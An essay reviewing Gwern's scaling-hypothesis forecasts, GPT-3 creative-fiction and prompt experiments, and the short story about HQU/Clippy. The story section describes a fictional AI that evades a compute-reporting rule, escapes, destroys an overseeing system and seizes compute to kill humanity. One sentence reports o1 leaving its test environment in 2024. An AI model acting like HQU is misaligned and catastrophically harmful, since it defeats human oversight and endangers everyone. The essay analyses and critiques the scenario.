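The comparison with people is even less reliable. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits per token. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 96 gigabytes made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 characters per token. That puts GPT-3 at roughly 0.6 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. This doesn't show that GPT-3 had overtaken people, because web pages contain a lot of repeated, easily predicted material and the human figure comes from different text. But Gwern had asked how anyone could deny full understanding to a model that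 reached 0.7, and GPT-3 still made elementary mistakes, so 0.7 is a poor threshold for it.

In a footnote to the essay, Gwern instead assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that scale in 2027. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it is extremely sensitive to the assumption. The guess was based on benchmarks that reported perplexity, and if people have half of GPT-3's perplexity rather than half its loss, the same formula gives only about 42,000 times the compute.

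In the formula, loss also falls towards zero as compute grows, which cannot be right, since nobody could predict every word of a text with certainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form of a scaling law, which adds a constant for the loss that no amount of compute removes, and treats such laws as descriptions of a limited range. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law.

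Even a perfect formula would predict only a model's loss. Gwern wrote in the essay that he didn't know what abilities a larger model would gain, and that nobody else seemed to know either.

### Nostalgebraist's objections

The best-argued criticism came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and built a Tumblr bot on it. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), nostalgebraist complained that OpenAI had made GPT-2 bigger and then spent most of the paper on standard benchmarks. The supposed learning from examples was especially puzzling to nostalgebraist. OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt for its arithmetic tests, and nostalgebraist asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. A test in which GPT-3 used an invented word correctly after reading its definition seemed far more remarkable to nostalgebraist,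 but the researchers had tried it only six times.

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the optimists' argument into four steps. Loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. It may go on falling until only true randomness remains. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. And models will gain intelligence fast enough along the way for this to matter soon. Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and disputed the fourth, because the abilities people care about might lie in a final sliver of loss that no affordable model would reach.

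Gwern replied that GPT-3 itself seemed much more intelligent than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist doubted that the tests showed this. When a larger model does better from a prompt, it may be better at the task, or only better at inferring which task the writer has in mind. Janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often had not attempted a translation, and might just repeat the French. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples made clear that this was the task. On most benchmarks, GPT-3 also scored about the same as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received a little training on each task, so either GPT-3 could do much more than prompting revealed, or its extra size had added very little.

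This is a serious objection to using few-shot scores as a measure of intelligence, and it weakens the evidence that Gwern found most persuasive. Nostalgebraist's own forecast did badly. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal", would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Before publishing the post in November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a new collection of tests, showed some abilities improving suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The claim about reasoning became untenable once models could prove difficult theorems. But those models had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nostalgebraist had recommended something similar as a test, in which the model is rewarded for using an ability, as a mouse is rewarded with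 food at the end of a maze. The models' success therefore doesn't show that larger text predictors would have learned to prove such theorems without reinforcement learning.

### Scoring the forecasts

Gwern's first forecast about the industry failed quickly. In the 2020 essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Gwern thought Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware but lacked conviction. That seemed right in October 2020, when no comparable model from another group had exceeded 17 billion parameters. By May 2022, several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that Google and DeepMind were prioritising scaling. Gwern had also asked in the 2020 essay whether GPT-3 would start a race towards models 100 times larger that handled video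 and robotics as well as text, and in October 2025 inserted the answer "Roughly, yes."

The 2022 follow-up made forecasts for the two years to about May 2024. Gwern has since added verdicts in brackets, and the page links to another person's evaluation from October 2024. Gwern expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Instead, they would use the models quietly for jobs such as ranking search results. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals hurried to follow. Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" and excuses it by saying that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient web page would be. That explains why Gwern got the date wrong, but the forecast covered two years of company behavior and assumed that caution would outweigh competition. The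 2016 essay on tool AI had expected competition to win.

Other predictions were more accurate. Gwern predicted that video would be the next medium AI mastered and doubted that whoever managed it would release the model. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024 and kept the model private. Gwern also expected parameter counts to stop growing at PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, because new research suggested that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers later put much more effort into data, but many stopped publishing the size of their models, so outsiders can't fully check the prediction. Gwern acknowledges that another prediction, that the largest vision models would no longer be fooled by deliberately misleading images, remains unproven.

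On self-driving cars, Gwern predicted "no major progress", because a car could not run the largest models and companies would struggle to make the technology reliable enough. The evidence from the two-year window is mixed. In August 2023 California regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, but two months later the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept growing, and by February 2025 it was giving more than 200,000 paid rides a week. That growth came too late to count against a forecast for 2024, but it makes Gwern's reasoning look weaker. Gwern had also suggested in the essay that a new company with no old equipment might solve the problem, but Waymo had been working on it since 2009.

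In the follow-up, Gwern suggested mathematics as a possible surprise, writing "Perhaps math?" Gwern thought automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly, because language models could now write code and work through problems step by step, and developers could combine them with search. The first big public success came shortly after the forecast period ended, in July 2024, when DeepMind's programs reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Gwern named the right field and roughly the right methods, but the forecast deserves less credit than a firm prediction because Gwern wrote only "perhaps" and gave no probability.

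### How much was compute?

In 2022 Gwern wrote that the recent progress in deep learning was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". Making better use of hardware can take a great deal of human ingenuity. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and only a little into more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the basis for Gwern's forecast about parameter counts, corrected this advice in March 2022. Its researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on more than four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and the smaller model performed better with the same compute.

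Chinchilla fits poorly with the simplest form of the strong scaling hypothesis, which attributes most progress to an ordinary architecture and a larger compute budget. Chinchilla's architecture was ordinary, but the improvement came from researchers finding a better way to use the same budget.

Gwern had allowed for some of this in the 2020 essay, which called GPT-3's design obsolete and cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Gwern later argued that compute comes first because researchers discover good algorithms by trial and error, and a laboratory with enough compute for only a few trials will abandon ideas that would have worked. This differs from the claim about simple networks. If compute matters because it lets researchers search for better methods, then the methods matter too, and DeepMind's supposed view that someone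 still had to find the right algorithms was less mistaken than the essay implied.

### Timelines and influence

Gwern made the argument about trial and error in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Gwern recalled that between 2005 and 2010, human-level AI had seemed to lie well beyond 2050. After 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, the expected date moved about two years closer every year. Gwern came to think that people had been too excited about AlphaGo, because reinforcement learning did not spread from games to harder problems as they had hoped, but the GPT models then removed that doubt.

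By 2024 Gwern considered 2028, a date associated with Anthropic, a good starting point for personal plans. Gwern reasoned mostly that someone who puts off a project for three years in the hope that an AI will do it loses little if the AI is late. This is a weaker claim than a median forecast, and 2028 has not yet arrived.

Patel introduced Gwern as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but did not name a decision that the essay had changed. The essay cannot have inspired OpenAI's original bet on scaling, since Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 already existed when Gwern wrote about it. Gwern credits people who believed in scaling earlier, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and attributes Google's change of course to the shock of ChatGPT. The essay's effect on public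 debate is easier to document. In 2021, nostalgebraist wrote a post that set out the case for scaling in order to dispute it. Nostalgebraist named Gwern as one of two writers who had made that case and quoted the essay at length.

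## Fiction with and about language models, 2019 to 2026

Gwern also tested language models by writing fiction and poetry with them. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, Gwern and Presser (2019) describe finetuning it, or training it further, on 117 megabytes of verse from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books.

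GPT-2 needed finetuning to write poetry because the plain model would often break off after a few lines and start a news article about Donald Trump. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted some of the finetuned model's verse in *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019). When the prompt came from Alexander Pope, who wrote in strict rhyming couplets, the model tended to begin well and then get steadily worse. In one sample, the model lost the rhymes first, then the metre, then the grammar, and by the end it was inventing words such as "wholubil". The good couplets still persuaded Scott Alexander that GPT-2's earlier failures at rhyme and metre had not been a fundamental limit.

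GPT-3 was too large for Gwern to finetune, but *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (Gwern 2020) reports that with prompting alone it wrote better poems than the largest finetuned GPT-2. GPT-2 had no information about Gwern, but GPT-3 produced an uncanny imitation of Gwern's writing from just the heading "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):".

Gwern measured the improvement by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five, or perhaps three, with GPT-3. These are one reader's rough estimates, but the change is too large to attribute to taste.

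### Prompts as programs

To give GPT-2 a new task, a user had to collect examples and retrain it. With GPT-3, the user could describe or demonstrate the task in ordinary language and rewrite the prompt until the output was right. Gwern called this method "prompt programming" and advised users to imagine that a person had already written the desired text, then ask how it would begin. A request for a simple summary could start, "My second grader asked me what this passage means".

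Scott Alexander had once asked whether a program could rewrite *Harry Potter* in the voice of Ernest Hemingway. When Gwern asked GPT-3 for this directly, it copied out the plot summary or produced a string of obscene one-line book reviews. Gwern then wrote a prompt with a topic line, a description of the parodies, the heading "By Ernest Hemingway" and the first few sentences of an example. GPT-3 finished the parody with lines such as "Death didn’t leave him less dead than he had been a second before." With that example in the prompt, it wrote versions for Jane Austen, P. G. Wodehouse and many others, though not all were parodies. Under George Orwell's name, it gave the opening sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* unchanged.

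Another experiment used Tom Swifties, jokes in which the adverb describing how Tom speaks puns on what he says. The prompt contained about 50, and GPT-3 wrote 40 more. Nearly all had the right form, but Gwern counted only four as definite puns and three as possible ones. One of the four paired the line "She was kind of cute before all that plastic surgery" with the adverb "cosmetically".

Gwern also gave GPT-3 the questions from the imaginary conversation in Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence. It added 34,957 to 70,764 and got 71,492 instead of 105,721. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, it combined lines by Gray, Spenser, Marvell, Shakespeare and Keats, none of them about the bridge. Gwern wondered whether the conversation had led the model to imitate a textbook of famous poems.

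The results also depended on the sampling settings. GPT-3 gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, makes each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into about 94 and 6. Gwern recommended a high temperature for fiction, where an unlikely word may be the interesting one, and a low temperature for questions with a single right answer.

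A second setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. A third, "best of", generates several complete answers and returns the one the model assigns the highest probability. This helps with trivia but can ruin a poem, because the most probable continuation of a famous poem is the rest of that poem. Gwern could not get a new version of "Jabberwocky" at any setting.

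### Why GPT-3 could not rhyme

GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 much less at rhymes and puns than at almost everything else. Gwern blamed the way the software splits text into tokens. GPT-3 receives numbers instead of letters, each standing for one of about 51,000 words and fragments of words, and two words that sound alike may have no fragment in common. The model can memorise that a particular pair rhymes, but it cannot easily work out a new rhyme from the spelling.

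Tests supported this explanation strongly for anagrams and arithmetic, but less completely for rhyme. GPT-3 solved anagrams better when Gwern put spaces between the letters, which gave each letter its own token. It often got Turing's sum exactly right when the numbers had commas, which break long numbers into consistent pieces. For rhyme, Gwern tried spacing out the letters and spelling the sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, but neither produced a breakthrough. Russian text seemed to reach the model one letter at a time, yet a user who asked for Russian rhymes got gibberish. Gwern suggested that GPT-3 had seen too little Russian to learn from. He later added that larger models had partly solved the problem by memorising more pairs.

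### What a failed prompt proves

Gwern concluded from these experiments that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A correct answer under one prompt shows that GPT-3 can solve the problem, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was unclear, the temperature too high or the text awkwardly split into tokens. Gwern compared this to giving an IQ test to a bored or hostile child, who could easily do badly on purpose but would struggle to do well by accident. Arram Sabeti made the same point in July 2020 after running four slightly different story prompts five times each and getting stories of very different quality.

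The rule was aimed at critics who published GPT-3's mistakes as evidence of what it could not do. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent sceptics, had tested it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3 finetuned on adventure stories. Players could not control all the settings. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the game's version had failed, it solved half of them, so those failures had been little evidence of GPT-3's limits. It still failed the other half.

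Gwern also cited a finding by Reynolds and McDonell that OpenAI's translation test had underestimated GPT-3. The model translated French worse with the ten examples in OpenAI's prompt than with only the labels "French" and "English". In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell called Gwern's collection the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities.

A good poem can also mislead readers about a model's ability, especially if someone picked it from many attempts. If a model writes a good poem with probability p, its chance of writing at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries on average has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one good poem in 100 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in five has a 67 per cent chance in five attempts. A page of selected poems could look the same for both. Gwern partly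 addressed this by guessing that the published samples were roughly the better of two on average, and by deleting bad passages instead of editing them. Readers cannot check that guess without the rejected samples.

The rule also makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the right prompt. Gwern nevertheless claimed that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. The claim was reasonable because Gwern gave a cause and a prediction, and many users had tried hard to disprove it and failed. To test whether GPT-3 could learn to tell odd from even counts, Gwern looked at the probabilities of the two answers, which stayed almost exactly equal however many examples the prompt contained. Those probabilities are better evidence than a list of wrong answers, because random sampling cannot have hidden a correct one. Critics who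 want to show that a model lacks an ability can likewise propose a cause and then search seriously for a prompt that works.

### A takeover in story form

In March 2022 Gwern published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story about a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability within hours or days. Gwern used the story to argue that such a takeoff could happen with the kinds of neural network and scaling effects that researchers already knew about.

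A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an automated search for better models because a reviewer has asked for error bars. The search, HQU (apparently HXU in an earlier version), descends from AutoML-Zero, a real Google project that evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. HQU stays below 50,000 petaflop/s-days, the threshold at which the researcher would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. This threshold is about 14 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

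In the first hours HQU develops meta-learning, as GPT-3 had, and learns to plan like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered games without being given the rules. During the night HQU goes through "grokking", a sudden change from memorising examples to solving the general problem, which researchers had seen in small networks. The change barely shows on the company's graphs. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and understands that a piece of software gives it its rewards.

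HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips and is named after the Microsoft Office assistant. A model that predicts text has to play the characters in it, an idea Gwern later set out in "It From Byte". HQU notices that Clippy's circumstances resemble its own and puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001 per cent. It also imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, and the imagined reward is so large that even this tiny chance changes HQU's decisions.

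As HQU begins to act a little like Clippy, it treats its own actions as evidence:

new odds of being Clippy = old odds × (chance that Clippy would act this way / chance that another AI would)

If the fraction is 100, the probability rises from 0.001 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, the level it reaches in the story before HQU escapes. The reasoning is faulty, because any AI that made the same calculation about rewards would act the same way, so the fraction should be close to 1. Gwern calls the idea delusional when it first appears. The plot still works despite HQU's mistake, because an AI that acts on the belief that it is Clippy is as dangerous as Clippy.

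After escaping, Clippy spends days acquiring computers. It uses them for search, in which a program examines many possible plans before choosing one. Gwern assumes that ten times the compute adds about 200 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 75 per cent. A hundredfold increase in compute would raise it to about 91 per cent.

LevAIthan, a government model about 100 times larger than HQU, is the only system that might stop Clippy. Its designers used factored cognition, which divides a problem among many weaker models that exchange messages people can read. The human checks keep it safe but slow it down, and Gwern invokes Amdahl's law here, as in the 2016 essay on tool AI. LevAIthan works out what is happening and tells its managers to shut everything down. They run it again to make sure, but Clippy destroys it first.

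Within about a week Clippy has trained a much more capable successor, using scaling laws to choose its size. Gwern calculates the compute available by then. HQU used 4,096 chips for a day, each worth eight ordinary devices, while Clippy uses half a billion devices for a week:

(500,000,000 × 7) / (4,096 × 8) ≈ 107,000

This makes Clippy's total about 1,000 times that of the largest human training run. In the story, humanity's share of all the compute ever spent on the largest runs falls to about 10 per cent, which looks too high. If the largest runs double every 18 months, as Gwern assumes, with one run per period, their combined compute is about twice that of the latest. Humanity's share would then be about 0.2 per cent. In the story, Clippy starts killing everyone within a month.

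### Did the citations support the plot?

Gwern linked to research papers throughout the story. Several readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk, found the number of links overwhelming. A reader called Jiro described them as a "Gish Gallop", a debating trick in which someone makes more claims than an opponent can answer. Others replied that the links supported successive steps of one argument, which is a normal use of citations.

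Gwern proposed publishing the story twice, first without links and then with them. Readers would at first take the technical language for invented jargon, then discover on a second reading that it was real. The final design is a single page that hides the links until the reader reaches the end. Gwern admitted to perhaps overestimating how many people would reread it.

Some links did not fully support the plot. A reader, LGS, pointed out that the MuZero link was meant to show a network learning to search inside itself, but MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. Nostalgebraist answered that MuZero's network is trained to predict the result of that search, so it might learn some of the process. LGS replied that the paper had no evidence that it did. Gwern changed the link to a page listing many papers, which did not settle the question.

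Nostalgebraist had a more fundamental objection, and could not work out what kind of program HQU was supposed to be. It seemed to contain one learning process inside another, and the outer one, evolution, needs an enormous number of trials. If computers in the story could run that many, slightly simpler models should already have been extremely powerful, and nostalgebraist asked why they had not taken over the world. The story partly answers this, since HQU gets lucky, LevAIthan's overseers slow it down, and the reporting rule exists because of an earlier disaster with an AI called FluttershAI. But luck explains only why HQU was first, not why the models just behind it were so harmless. Nostalgebraist was asking whether HQU's parts would work together, which citations showing that each part exists do not answer.

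Another reader asked why HQU would try to maximise reward at all. Strengthening the actions that earned reward in the past does not obviously produce a system that pursues a reward it has never received. Gwern explains HQU's behaviour by giving it an internal model that estimates the reward from imagined futures, but the story assumes that training would produce this mechanism.

Other readers criticized practical details. An anonymous cryptography researcher said that no working system would handle numbers the way the story's cryptocurrency does, because that method would be far too slow. Gwern replied that real cryptocurrencies were full of equally bad decisions. Some readers doubted that software could quickly build factories. Gwern answered that Clippy had other weapons and could solve the problem of supplies later. PoignardAzur, another commenter, accepted that Clippy might kill everyone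 but expected that it would then have to race to keep its power stations running and spare parts available.

The narrator confused some readers by insisting that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adding, "The deaths, however, are real." Gwern confirmed that this was mockery, and argued that a system that can do everything a conscious planner can is just as dangerous if it isn't conscious.

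In 2024, o1 left its test environment to complete an ordinary task, but it did not then spread across the internet as Clippy does.

### Writing for future models

Developers turn a text predictor into a polite assistant by asking people to rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This finetuning created a new problem for writers. Gwern noted that versions of GPT-3 trained this way repeated memorised jokes even more than the original model did, but thought the training could also help with poetry. A model that has practised writing in a poet's style may be less likely to recite the poet's work.

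Ordinary tests can miss this sameness. If 100 people ask for a poem about autumn, each may get a good one, and a judge who reads only one will not notice that all 100 are nearly identical. Measuring diversity requires comparing the answers with one another. Gwern addressed the problem in a 2024 page, "Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity", which appears in Gwern's *‘GPT poetry’ directory*.

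The directory also lists seven poems published under the shared credit "Gwern et al": one from 2022, one from 2024 and five from 2025, including "Bell, Crow, Moon: 11 Variations". The GPT-3 page had used bold type to separate Gwern's words from the model's, because its aim was to show what the model could do. A poem with a shared credit is weaker evidence of that.

In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Gwern gave another reason to write in public, comparing it to voting on what future models will be like, because developers train them on online writing. GPT-3's imitation of Gwern shows that one person's writing can leave a recognisable trace in a model, but not that an essay can change a model's values, which would be a much larger effect.

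Readers of the Clippy story had already seen a problem with this idea, since the AI in the story goes wrong after reading about another AI that does. A commenter called iceman posted a long message, apparently meant for future models, insisting that they were more likely to be CelestAI, a *My Little Pony* fan fiction character who wants to satisfy human values. Yitz suggested filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI. Another reader replied that HQU copies Clippy because Clippy's plan promises a huge reward, and that a story about a friendly AI would offer it no such plan. Someone else asked Gwern to keep web crawlers away from the page, but the Internet Archive already had several copies.
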